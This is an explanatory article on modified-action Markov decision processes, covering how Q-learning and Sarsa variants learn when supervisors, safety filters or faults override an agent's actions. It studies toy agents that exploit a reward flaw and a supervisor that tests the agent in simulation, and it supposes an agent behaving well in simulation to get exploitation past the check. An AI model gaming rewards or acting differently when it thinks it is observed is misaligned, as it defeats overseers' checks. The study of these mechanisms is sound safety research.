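# Modified-action Markov decision processes: which reinforcement learning algorithms ignore overrides of their actions

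## What is the problem, and what must a reader know about reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Most of the theory assumes that the action the agent picks is the one carried out. A modified-action Markov decision process is a mathematical model for cases where a person, a safety filter or a worn-out motor changes that action. Langlois and Everitt (2021) introduced the model in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* to study how standard learning algorithms behave in such cases.

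Suppose a car learns to drive with a safety driver on board, who takes the wheel and steers it back whenever it drifts towards the edge of the road. After training, the driver will be gone. The car may have learned to keep to its lane. It may instead have learned that drifting is safe because somebody always corrects the course, which becomes dangerous once the driver is gone. Or it may have learned to avoid the narrow roads where the driver tends to act. The learning rule, meaning the formula by which the car turns experience into later behaviour, affects which of these it learns, even when the roads, the driver and the rewards are identical.

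### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning usually models the problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step, the agent observes a state s, which describes the situation, and takes an action a. It receives a reward R(s, a), which is a single number, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P_S(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. In the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) treat this as a requirement that the state contain everything about the past that still affects the future.

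The person who builds the model partly decides what counts as an action. Sutton and Barto give the example of driving, where the actions could be movements of the pedals and the wheel, torques at the tyres, twitches of the muscles, or choices of where to go. Their general rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. By that rule, a safety driver is part of the environment, though an unusual part, because the driver can override the actions that the model treats as the agent's own choices.

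A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) that the agent takes action a in state s. The return is the sum of all rewards from some moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly the weight on later rewards shrinks. A reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 2 for γ = 0.5. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible expected return from every starting state.

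In a toy version of the example, still without a driver, the car is either in the middle of its lane or at the edge, and it can hold its course or correct it. Correcting slows the car, so it brings less reward.

| State | Action | Reward | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | hold | 3 | the car drifts to the edge |
| Middle | correct | 1 | the car stays in the middle |
| Edge | correct | 0 | the car returns to the middle |
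| Edge | hold | −10 | the car leaves the road and the episode ends |

Let γ be 0.5. Nobody would discount so steeply for real driving, but it keeps the sums short.

### Action values and the Bellman equations

The action value Q_π(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. The action a need not be one that π would choose, which makes Q_π useful for comparing what the policy does with what it might do instead.

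A return is the reward of the present step plus γ times the return from the next step. Taking expectations on both sides gives the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q_π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P_S(s′ | s, a) Σ_a′ π(a′ | s′) Q_π(s′, a′)

The optimal action value Q∗(s, a) is the highest value that any policy achieves for that state and action. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

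Q∗(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P_S(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q∗(s′, a′)

The two equations differ only in how they treat the next action a′. The equation for a fixed policy averages over the actions that the policy would take in s′, while the equation for Q∗ uses the best action available there. Once Q∗ is known, the agent can follow an optimal policy by picking the action with the highest value in each state. This policy is called greedy with respect to Q∗.

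In the toy car, Q∗ is 4 for holding in the middle, 3 for correcting in the middle, 2 for correcting at the edge and −10 for holding at the edge. Each value satisfies the equation. For example, holding in the middle gives a reward of 3 and leads to the edge, where the best action is worth 2, so its value is 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4.

Policy iteration is a classical way to compute such numbers. It alternates between computing the action values of the current policy and making the policy greedy with respect to them. Suppose the car starts with a cautious policy that corrects everywhere. From the middle it collects 1 at every step, for a return of 2, and from the edge its return is 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. Holding once in the middle and correcting afterwards would return 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5, which is more than 2, so the greedy step switches the policy in the middle from "correct" to "hold". The new policy has a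 return of 4 from the middle and 2 from the edge. Correcting in the middle would now yield 3 and holding at the edge would yield −10, so neither change is an improvement and the procedure stops.

The policy improvement theorem guarantees that the greedy step never makes a policy worse. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so the improvements must eventually stop, and Sutton and Barto show that they stop only at an optimal policy. This is because, when a policy is greedy with respect to its own action values, the average value over its next actions equals the maximum, so its Bellman equation becomes the Bellman optimality equation.

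### Q-learning and Sarsa

Policy iteration in this form needs the rewards and transition probabilities in advance. A learning agent usually has neither. It keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) and adjusts one entry after each step, using what it has just experienced. Suppose that action a in state s has brought reward r and led to state s′. The two best-known rules for the adjustment are these:

| Algorithm | Update |
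|---|---|
| Q-learning | Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ] |
| Sarsa | Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ], where a′ is the action the agent takes in s′ |

The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves towards its target, the part of the bracket before the minus sign. Sarsa is named after the five items in its update: s, a, r, s′, a′. Both rules use an existing estimate in place of all future rewards.

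One update by hand shows the difference. Let α be 0.5, and suppose that partway through training the toy car has these estimates:

| | hold | correct |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | 2 | 1 |
| Edge | −4 | 2 |

The car is in the middle, holds its course, receives a reward of 3 and drifts to the edge. Q-learning can update its table from this information alone. The highest entry at the edge is 2, so the target is 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, and the entry for holding in the middle rises from 2 to 2 + 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 3.

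Sarsa has to wait for the car's next action before it can update. If the car corrects, the target is again 4 and the entry again becomes 3. If the car holds at the edge, the target is 3 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1, and the entry falls to 2 + 0.5 × (1 − 2) = 1.5. Sarsa's estimate for the same drift from the middle to the edge therefore depends on what the car does next, which would not affect the Q-learning estimate.

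### Exploration

The car would hold at the edge in order to explore, even though the value of that action in its table is −4. An agent that is always greedy may never try an action that looked bad early on, and its estimate for that action then stays wrong. The usual remedy is an ε-greedy policy. The agent takes the greedy action with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε it picks at random from all the actions, including the greedy one. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the greedy action has probability 0.95 and the other 0.05. In the example, Sarsa would then move the entry to 3 in 95% of cases and to 1.5 in the rest, for an average of 2.925.

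Learning guarantees depend on coverage, the condition that the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often. Sutton and Barto use the same word for a weaker condition, that the agent at least occasionally takes every action that the policy under study would take. In an ordinary MDP, an ε-greedy agent tries every action in each state it keeps returning to.

Because agents explore, textbooks also distinguish between on-policy and off-policy methods. An on-policy method estimates or improves the policy that is making the decisions. An off-policy method estimates or improves a target policy using data generated by a different policy, called the behaviour policy. Sarsa is on-policy because the a′ in its update comes from the ε-greedy policy that drives the car, including its exploratory actions. Q-learning is off-policy because the maximum in its update belongs to a greedy policy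 that the car does not always follow. Langlois and Everitt show that this label does not determine how an algorithm responds to a safety driver.

The distinction matters in practice even when nobody interferes. Sutton and Barto compare Q-learning and Sarsa on a small grid where the agent has to walk along a cliff to reach a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. With ε fixed at 0.1, Q-learning found the shortest path, which runs right along the edge, and its random moves sometimes made it fall. Sarsa found a longer path further from the edge and collected more reward during training.

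The toy car behaves the same way if the penalty for leaving the road rises from 10 to 100. Q-learning still learns to prefer holding in the middle, with a value of 4, to correcting, with a value of 3, because the penalty appears only in an entry that the maximum never selects. For Sarsa with ε = 0.1, each visit to the edge now carries a 5% chance of losing 100. The values consistent with this behaviour are about 0.95 for holding in the middle and 1.95 for correcting, so the Sarsa car stays away from the edge.

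This gap arises because the agents never stop exploring. Sutton and Barto note that in the cliff example, both methods would converge to the optimal policy if ε shrank gradually. Sarsa's policy would then become greedy in the limit, so it would no longer have to allow for random slips.

### Tables and neural networks

All of this assumes tabular learning, with a separate entry for each pair of state and action. The classical convergence proofs make the same assumption. Chris Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989, and he and Peter Dayan published a rigorous convergence proof in 1992. Singh, Jaakkola, Littman and Szepesvári published one for Sarsa in 2000. Both proofs require coverage and suitably shrinking learning rates, and the Sarsa proof also requires a policy that becomes greedy in the limit.

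Many problems have too many states for a table. Backgammon has about 10²⁰, and a camera image from a moving car hardly ever repeats. Practical systems therefore use function approximation, in which a formula with adjustable parameters, today usually a neural network, computes the action values from the state. An update for one situation shifts the estimates for many others, including some the agent has never visited. This lets the system generalise, but it is also why the tabular proofs do not carry over. Bista's open textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches the tabular methods first and lists the assumption that tabular convergence transfers to neural networks as a practical pitfall. The convergence theorems of Langlois and Everitt also cover only the tabular case.

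### One optimal policy, reached by different routes

Langlois and Everitt sort learning algorithms by which of three conditions the final policy is meant to satisfy. The first is that the policy maximises expected return, which is the aim of methods that try out whole policies and keep those that score well. The second is that the policy is greedy with respect to a solution of the Bellman optimality equation, which is the aim of Q-learning. The third is that the policy is greedy with respect to its own action values, as in policy iteration and Sarsa. In an ordinary MDP these conditions are equivalent.

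For example, with the toy car and the original penalty of 10, policy iteration, the values in Q∗ and a comparison of whole policies all select the same behaviour, which is to hold in the middle and correct at the edge. Starting from the middle, this policy returns 4, while any policy that corrects in the middle returns 2 and a policy that holds everywhere returns 3 + 0.5 × (−10) = −2.

As long as nobody touches the wheel, these methods differ in how fast the car learns and how much reward it loses while learning, but they are all meant to learn the same policy. This equivalence depends on the next action a′ having only one meaning, which it does when the car always carries out the action its policy selects. With a safety driver in the car, a′ could be either the action the car proposed or the action the driver carried out, so the learning rules may lead to different policies.

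## How does a modified-action MDP describe an override?

Langlois and Everitt keep the ordinary MDP and add one component, which determines the action that the environment carries out. A modified-action Markov decision process, or MAMDP, is a tuple

(S, A, P_S, P_A, R, γ)

S is the finite set of states, A is the finite set of actions, and P_S, R and γ are the usual transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor. The new component is the action selection function P_A, where P_A(a | π, s) is the probability that the environment executes action a in state s when the agent has policy π. Removing P_A leaves the underlying MDP, which is the same environment without overrides. An ordinary MDP is the special case where P_A(a | π, s) = π(a | s).

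Rewards and transitions depend on the executed action. If the safety driver corrects the car's course, the car receives the reward for the correction, whatever action it had proposed.

P_A takes the whole policy as input, so the chance of an override in one state may depend on what the agent would do in other states. The policy can also contain more than action probabilities. If it is a neural network, a MAMDP can describe a supervisor who tries to interpret the network's activations and lets the agent proceed only if they look acceptable.

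### Virtual and empirical policies

The virtual policy π is the one the agent specifies. The empirical policy π̇ is the distribution of executed actions, so π̇(a | s) = P_A(a | π, s). Suppose the driver in the toy car always corrects at the edge and never touches the wheel in the middle. Then P_A(correct | π, edge) = 1 for every policy π. If the car's virtual policy is to hold everywhere, its empirical policy is to hold in the middle and correct at the edge. With γ = 0.5, its return from the middle is 4 with the driver and −2 without.

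An optimal policy for a MAMDP is a virtual policy that maximises the expected return when P_A selects the executed actions. With this driver, a policy that holds everywhere has a return of 4, and so does one that holds in the middle and corrects at the edge. Both are optimal in the MAMDP, but only the second is optimal in the underlying MDP, so the return during training is not enough to tell whether the car has learned to steer or depends on the driver.

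At each step, the learner in this model gives its current policy to the environment and observes the executed action, the reward and the next state. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws the MAMDP as a causal diagram with one node for the agent's decision and another for the decision after any override. The agent's decision affects the next state only through the second node. The agent knows the state when it decides, but not the result of the modification, so the car cannot wait to see whether the driver will override it before proposing an action.

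### Constraints, faults, noise and supervisors

A simple use of P_A is to forbid some actions in some states:

P_A(a | π, s) = π(a | s) / Z(s, π) if a is allowed in s, and 0 otherwise

Here Z(s, π) is the total probability that the policy gives to the allowed actions. Dividing by it, which is called renormalisation, makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1. If a policy chooses among three actions and the third is forbidden, Z is 0.8 in this example:

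| | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual policy | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Empirical policy | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |

The formula is undefined for a policy that puts all its probability on forbidden actions, because Z is then 0. Programs that play strategy games avoid this problem with invalid action masking, which Huang and Ontañón (2020) analysed in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*. The policy network gives each action a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive probabilities. Before that step, the program replaces the score of every invalid action with a huge negative number. In their example, four actions start with a probability of 0.25 each. When one is invalid, the other three rise to 0.33 each.

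Huang and Ontañón also removed the mask after training, in a small game where the agent harvests resources. The agents scored 40 on every map size with the mask, but without it their average score fell to 33.5 on the smallest map and to about 17 on the two largest. This is probably because the masked update doesn't change the scores the policy gives invalid actions, so the agents never learned to avoid those actions on their own.

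A random actuator fault has a different form. Suppose that with probability p a motor ignores its command and performs action a with probability f(a) instead:

P_A(a | π, s) = (1 − p) π(a | s) + p f(a)

If the toy car's steering jams 20% of the time and a jammed car holds its course, a policy that always selects a correction will produce one only 80% of the time. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) simulate a drone that loses its radio link and flies straight ahead until the link returns, whatever action its navigation policy selects.

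An agent can also cause such a fault itself. In one of Langlois and Everitt's test environments, the agent can drink a bottle of whisky, after which a random action replaces its own with probability 0.9. The state records whether the agent has drunk the whisky, so p is 0 before and 0.9 afterwards.

Exploration noise is the same formula with p = ε and an equal chance for every action:

P_A(a | π, s) = (1 − ε) π(a | s) + ε / |A|

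|A| is the number of actions. If π is greedy, the result is the ε-greedy policy from ordinary Q-learning. The designer can therefore count exploration as part of the agent's policy or as a modification of it.

A supervisor who inspects the policy needs the full generality of P_A. Let q(π, s) be the probability that the supervisor, after examining π, steps in and aborts the task in state s. Then:

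- P_A(a | π, s) = (1 − q(π, s)) π(a | s) for every action other than Abort
- P_A(Abort | π, s) = (1 − q(π, s)) π(Abort | s) + q(π, s)

The supervisor may examine what π would do in situations that the agent is not in. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues study a related case, in which the environment can simulate the agent and respond to its hypothetical behaviour.

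The model also covers policy compression. An engineer may have to round the weights of a trained network so that it runs on a small chip, and the rounded network may choose different actions. The same weights determine the network's behaviour in every state, so the change rounding makes to the action probabilities in one state generally depends on more than the original probabilities there.

However, P_A does not depend on the past, so if a driver keeps the wheel for ten seconds after taking over, the state has to record who is in control. Langlois and Everitt met this problem in a gridworld where a supervisor may interrupt the agent at a certain cell. In the original design, an interruption continued for the rest of the episode, so later interruptions depended on an earlier event. They added a cell, moved the interrupted agent into it, and had the supervisor interrupt every action there.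 The agent's position then contained all the information needed to model the interruptions.

Conrad and colleagues instead let the action selection function depend on the whole history of observations and actions, partly because their drone does not observe its full state. Under their rule, the drone executes the active supervisor's command if there is one, and the policy's proposed action otherwise. The rule builds on Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's earlier scheme for interruptions.

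### Simulation-Oversight

Langlois and Everitt built a small environment, Simulation-Oversight, in which the learning algorithms behave differently. It represents a supervisor who uses an imperfect simulation of the agent to decide whether the agent may do a real task.

Each episode starts in the state Choice, where the agent chooses to work in reality or in a simulation. It gets its choice 90% of the time and the opposite 10% of the time, which ensures that it experiences both. In either place, it can complete the task as intended or exploit a flaw in the reward function for 1 more unit of reward. It can also abort in any state.

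| State | Action | Reward | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Real | 0 | Real with probability 0.9, Sim with probability 0.1 |
| Choice | Sim | 0 | Sim with probability 0.9, Real with probability 0.1 |
| Sim | Complete | 0 | the episode ends |
| Sim | Exploit | 1 | the episode ends |
| Real | Complete | 2 | the episode ends |
| Real | Exploit | 3 | the episode ends |
| Any | Abort | −3 | the episode ends |

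The discount factor is 1, so the return is the sum of the rewards. This sum is finite because an episode has at most two actions.

The table describes the underlying MDP. The 10% slip in Choice belongs to its transitions and does not count as an action modification. The override happens only in Real. When the agent arrives there, the supervisor runs its policy on Sim. If the simulated action is Exploit, the supervisor forces the agent to abort in Real. Otherwise, the agent acts as it likes. Writing e for π(Exploit | Sim), the action selection function in Real is:

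- P_A(a | π, Real) = (1 − e) π(a | Real) for Complete and Exploit
- P_A(Abort | π, Real) = (1 − e) π(Abort | Real) + e

In Choice and Sim, the environment executes whatever the agent proposes.

Suppose a policy always completes the task in Real but exploits in Sim 30% of the time. The supervisor's decision depends only on the policy's behaviour in Sim, so it aborts 30% of the policy's visits to Real. The policy's expected reward in Real is then 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−3) = 0.5, although it never proposes anything improper there.

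The honest policy chooses Real and completes the task wherever it ends up. Its expected return is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. The supervisor never has a reason to step in, so the virtual and empirical policies are identical, and the expected return would be the same without the supervisor. This is also the highest expected return an agent can get without ever exploiting the flaw.

### When an ordinary MDP is enough

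Some action modifications do not need a new kind of model. Suppose the executed action depends only on the state and the proposed action, apart from chance. Let K(a | s, b) be the probability that the environment executes a when the agent proposes b in state s. Then:

P_A(a | π, s) = Σ_b π(b | s) K(a | s, b)

An ordinary MDP can absorb this modification if its actions are the agent's proposals. Its transitions and rewards are averages over what the environment might execute:

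P′_S(s′ | s, b) = Σ_a K(a | s, b) P_S(s′ | s, a)

R′(s, b) = Σ_a K(a | s, b) R(s, a)

Every policy has the same expected return in this new MDP as in the MAMDP. For the car whose steering jams 20% of the time, proposing to correct at the edge returns the car to the middle with probability 0.8 and sends it off the road with probability 0.2, so its expected reward is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−10) = −2. An ordinary MDP can contain an unreliable action like this.

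The effects of exploration noise and the whisky can be included in the transition probabilities in the same way. Sutton and Barto do this in a proof about policies that must keep exploring. They move the requirement to explore into an imaginary environment that sometimes replaces the agent's action with a random one.

Many safety filters also fit this form. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. A designer can treat such a filter as part of the environment, as in the formulas above, or as part of the policy. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, both treatments have the same optimal value function, although some algorithms learn differently depending on the treatment.

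The conversion also works in reverse. The 10% slip in Choice could be written as an action modification that sometimes swaps the agent's choice, without changing any policy's return.

Langlois and Everitt remark that a designer can treat a modification as a state transition only when P_A is a function of π(s). For a randomised policy, π(s) is a list of action probabilities. The remark holds if the new MDP treats the whole list as the agent's action. If the action is a single proposal drawn from the list, the condition is too weak, because P_A must also have the averaging form with a fixed K.

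The renormalised constraint lacks this form because the replacement for a proposal of a₃ depends on the probabilities of the other proposals. In the numerical example above, the forbidden action a₃ had a probability of 0.2, which renormalisation divided between a₁ and a₂ in the ratio 5 to 3. If the virtual policy had been 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the ratio would have been 1 to 3. A simple remedy is to use an ordinary MDP that leaves the forbidden actions out of the set available in each state.

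Another of Langlois and Everitt's environments has no such remedy. It has a single state and three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The environment executes each action with a probability proportional to exp(−3π(a | s)), so the less likely the policy makes an action, the more often the environment executes it. An agent that always proposes the third action gets an expected reward of 0.46, the highest of any deterministic policy. An agent that proposes the second action with probability 1/3 and the third with probability 2/3 gets 0.58. An ordinary finite MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy, so no ordinary MDP over these three proposals can reproduce this environment.

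When the modification depends on what the policy would do in other states, a reward function cannot capture it, even if the whole list of probabilities is treated as the action. In Simulation-Oversight, suppose two policies always propose Exploit in Real, but one completes the task in Sim and the other exploits there. In Real, the first receives 3, while the second is forced to abort and receives −3. Both policies behave identically in Real, so no reward function based on the state and the agent's behaviour in it can give both results.

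*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies a broader class of problems, in which transitions and rewards may depend directly on the policy. In one example, a self-driving car has a reputation for caution, and other drivers cut it off more often because they expect it to yield.

They also give a numerical version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to what it expects the agent to do. An agent receives 10 if it always takes one box and 5 if it always takes both. But for any fixed policy, taking both boxes brings 5 more than taking one, because the predictor has already responded to the policy. The optimal policy therefore does not satisfy the Bellman optimality equation. Bell and colleagues add that an optimal policy may not exist if a slight change in the policy can make the outcome jump.

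Even when an ordinary MDP can represent an override, the learner's data matches that MDP only if the learner records the action it proposed. Langlois and Everitt's versions of Q-learning and Sarsa record the executed action instead, so each recorded reward and transition follows the rules of the underlying MDP.

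## Why do Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learn as if there were no override?

Suppose an agent in Simulation-Oversight reaches Real and proposes Exploit, and the supervisor makes it abort. The agent loses 3 units of reward. Q-learning records this loss under Abort, the action the environment executed, and leaves the value of Exploit unchanged. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, a variant of Sarsa, therefore learn the action values of the underlying MDP, provided the environment still executes every action often enough.

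### The algorithms step by step

On a MAMDP, Q-learning keeps a table of values Q(s, a), which can start anywhere, and a table of counts N(s, a), which starts at 0. In each state s, it goes through these steps:

1. Derive a policy π from the table, for example an ε-greedy one.
2. Submit π to the environment, which draws an action a from P_A(· | π, s) and executes it.
3. Observe a, the reward r and the next state s′.
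4. Add 1 to N(s, a).
5. Move Q(s, a) towards r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′), with a learning rate of 1/N(s, a).

Ordinary Q-learning differs only in step 2, where it picks the action itself. On a MAMDP, each update changes only the entry for the executed action and doesn't use the action the agent proposed.

With a learning rate of 1/N(s, a), each entry is the average of all the targets it has received, so the first update completely replaces the initial value. But if the environment never executes an action, its entry keeps its initial value.

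Virtual Sarsa differs from Q-learning only in its target. When the agent reaches s′, the algorithm samples an action a′ from the agent's own policy π(· | s′) and moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ Q(s′, a′). It uses a′ only for this update. The environment draws the action it executes in s′ separately, from P_A. Orseau and Armstrong's earlier algorithm Safe Sarsa uses the same idea. Sampling also avoids searching all actions for the highest value, which can take a lot of computation when there are many actions.

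In the following episode of Simulation-Oversight, the table already contains the correct values for Real, which are 2 for Complete, 3 for Exploit and −3 for Abort:

| State | Proposed action | Executed action | Reward | Entry updated | Q-learning target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Real | Real | 0 | Choice, Real | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Real | Exploit | Abort | −3 | Real, Abort | −3 |

The agent expected 3 and received −3, but the entry for Exploit is still 3. The entry for Abort was already −3, so the second update changes nothing. Virtual Sarsa usually has the same target in the first row. With ε = 0.1 and three actions, it samples Exploit for its update 93.3% of the time and each of the other two actions 3.3% of the time, regardless of what the supervisor does next.

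### Why the action selection function drops out

The supervisor affects how often each entry is updated. But the recorded rewards and transitions still follow the underlying MDP, so the override affects an entry's average target only if it affects the rule for picking the next action.

Q-learning is designed to satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, which contains R, P_S, γ and a maximum over the next actions, but not P_A. Langlois and Everitt prove in Proposition 2 that Q and π satisfy this equation and the greedy condition on a MAMDP if and only if they are the optimal action values and an optimal policy of the underlying MDP. The proof is simply that the equations are the same in both models, but Langlois and Everitt count the proposition among their more significant results because it holds for every possible P_A, including those that depend on the whole policy.

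Virtual Sarsa has a different target, defined by two conditions: the table satisfies the Bellman equation for the virtual policy π, and π is greedy with respect to that table. P_A is again absent, because the equation weights the next actions by π(a′ | s′). If it weighted them by P_A(a′ | π, s′) instead, the override would enter the equation. Policy iteration in an ordinary MDP stops when the same two conditions hold, so by the policy improvement theorem only the optimal action values of the underlying MDP and an optimal policy satisfy them (Proposition 3).

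Both propositions require the reward to depend only on the state and the executed action. Suppose a designer tries to discourage exploitation by subtracting 5 from the agent's reward for every override. A forced Abort would then give −8 and a voluntary one −3, so the learned value of Abort would settle at an average that depends on how often the supervisor overrides the agent. The penalty would violate the model's assumption and still fail to discourage exploitation, because it would lower the value of Abort and leave Exploit at 3.

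### What the agent expects and what it earns

In Simulation-Oversight, the underlying MDP gives Exploit the highest value in both places, 3 in Real and 1 in Sim. The values in Choice follow from the 10% chance of ending up in the wrong place:

- Choosing Real is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8.
- Choosing Sim is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

The greedy policy therefore chooses Real and proposes Exploit wherever it ends up. Since it would exploit in Sim, the supervisor stops it on every visit to Real, so it actually earns 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6 per episode. The honest policy would earn 1.8.

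More training does not close the gap between 2.8 and −2.6, because both are correct values for the policy, the first without the supervisor and the second with it. The table contains only the larger number, so the agent has no reason to avoid Real.

The agent also has no reason to behave well in Sim to escape the override. Completing the task would persuade the supervisor to let the agent exploit in Real, but the table gives Complete in Sim a value of 0 and Exploit a value of 1. None of the equations connects the agent's behaviour in Sim with its reward in Real.

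### The convergence theorems

Propositions 2 and 3 describe the tables that solve each set of equations. Two further theorems show when learning reaches them:

- Theorem 6: Q-learning on a MAMDP converges with probability 1 to the optimal action values of the underlying MDP if the environment executes every action in every state infinitely often.
- Theorem 7: Virtual Sarsa converges to the same values under the same coverage condition, if its policy also becomes greedy in the limit.

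Both assume finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1. They also require that, for each entry, the learning rates have an infinite sum, so that the estimate can move as far as necessary, and that the squares of the rates have a finite sum, so that random errors average out. The rate 1/N meets both requirements, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, while 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … comes to about 1.64.

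The proof relies on the average target of each update having a smaller worst-case error than the current table. Let d be the largest difference between any entry in the table and the corresponding entry of Q∗. In a given next state, the action with the highest value in the table has a value in Q∗ that is at most d lower, so the highest value in Q∗ is also at most d lower. The same reasoning works with the two tables swapped, so the two maxima differ by at most d. The update multiplies the maximum by γ, so the average target is within γd of the correct value.

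With γ = 0.9, a table whose worst error is 10 produces average targets with a worst error of at most 9. Once the updates have brought every entry within about 9 of Q∗, the next average targets are within about 8.1, and so on towards 0. An operation that shrinks distances in this way is called a contraction. Coverage matters because a single entry that is never updated can keep the worst error from shrinking.

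The maximum matters because a small change in the table changes it by at most the same amount, whereas the value of the executed next action can jump. If the agent is nearly indifferent between Complete and Exploit in Sim, a tiny change in the table can flip the supervisor's decision in Real and so change the next action's value from 3 to −3. Langlois and Everitt derive Theorems 6 and 7 from a more general theorem whose proof does not account for such jumps, but the maximum keeps this flaw from affecting either one.

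Virtual Sarsa's target uses the value of a sampled next action instead of the maximum value, which adds an error. If the policy is ε-greedy, this error is at most proportional to ε, so it vanishes as ε shrinks to 0. The proof for Q-learning then also applies to virtual Sarsa.

Langlois and Everitt kept ε at 0.1 in their experiments, so Theorem 7 does not strictly apply to those runs. With a fixed ε, virtual Sarsa's average target still does not depend on P_A. In Simulation-Oversight, the agent would still choose Real, because its value for Real would settle at about 2.57 instead of 2.8, and its value for Sim at about 1.03 instead of 1.2.

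Neither theorem gives a rate of convergence, and convergence can be very slow with the learning rate 1/N. In a task with one state, one action, a reward of 1 at every step and γ = 0.9, the correct value is 10. Starting from 0, the estimate is only about 7.6 after a million updates, because the average includes all the early targets, which were too low. With a fixed learning rate of 0.1, the estimate is within 0.001 of 10 after a thousand updates.

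Langlois and Everitt ran into this problem in Off-Switch, their gridworld with interruptions, where a learning rate of 1/N was extremely slow to spread the reward lost to a permanent interruption through the table. In *MAMDP Experiments*, the code published with the paper, Langlois uses a fixed learning rate for this environment instead. This speeds up learning but breaks the condition on the squares of the learning rates, so the estimates can keep fluctuating and the theorems no longer apply.

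### Coverage when somebody can intervene

In an ordinary MDP, a designer can ensure coverage through the choice of policy, because the environment executes whatever action the agent chooses. In a MAMDP, coverage also depends on P_A. Langlois and Everitt point out that no general rule for the policy can guarantee coverage, and that some actions may never be executed even if the agent is ε-greedy.

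Coverage does hold in Simulation-Oversight with ε = 0.1. Once the agent has learned to exploit, it picks Exploit in the simulation with probability 0.933, so the supervisor lets it act freely on 6.7% of its visits to Real. The environment then executes the following:

| Action in Real | Probability that the agent proposes it | Probability that the environment executes it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 93.3% | 6.2% |
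| Complete | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| Abort | 3.3% | 93.6% |

The 6.2% is enough to keep the value of Exploit at 3, no matter how many forced aborts occur in between. At these rates, a run of 10 million steps, the length Langlois and Everitt used, would include more than 250,000 executions of Exploit in Real and almost 10,000 of Complete.

Shrinking ε towards 0, as Theorem 7 requires, makes coverage harder under this supervisor. If ε is 1/n in the nth episode, an agent in an ordinary MDP with episodes like these would still try every action infinitely often, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. Under this supervisor, Complete happens in Real only if the agent deviates from Exploit in the simulation and then picks Complete in reality. The probability of both is 2ε/3 × ε/3 = 2ε²/9. The sum of these probabilities over all episodes is finite, so with probability 1 the agent completes the real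 task only finitely many times.

A slower schedule, such as ε = 1/√n, restores coverage. The faster schedule would do little harm in this environment, since completing the real task always gives a reward of 2 and a single execution sets the entry correctly. If the reward were noisy, a few unlucky attempts could leave the value of Complete too low forever.

Some action modifications give the agent experience of more actions than it would propose itself. Langlois and Everitt describe an environment with three actions, in which actions the agent is unlikely to propose are executed more often. If the agent always proposes the first action, that action is executed about 2% of the time and each of the others about 49% of the time. The agent therefore learns the correct value of every action without exploring.

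### A block with no exceptions

Coverage fails completely if the supervisor never lets an action through. Return to the task with one state, γ = 0.9 and an action that pays 1, and add a second action that the environment always replaces with the first. The agent can propose the blocked action as often as it likes, but its entry never changes. The final table therefore depends on that entry's initial value:

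| Initial value of the blocked action | Final value of the blocked action | Final value of the allowed action | Action the agent proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | allowed |
| 20 | 20 | 19 | blocked |

In the second row, the maximum in the target always selects the blocked action, so the learned value of the allowed action is 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. The agent proposes the blocked action forever, and the environment always replaces it. The same happens with any initial value above 10. The true return is 10 in both rows, so an engineer who monitors only the return would see no difference. Designers sometimes choose high initial values on purpose, so that the agent tries every action until experience lowers its estimates. Here the blocked action is never executed, so its estimate never falls.

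*Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) describes the general effect of missing data in a table, treating an action that never occurs in the data as if it ended the episode with a reward equal to the action's initial estimate. In the example, the initial value is 20, so Q-learning finds the optimal policy for an imaginary task in which the blocked action ends the episode with a reward of 20, regardless of what the action would do if it were not blocked.

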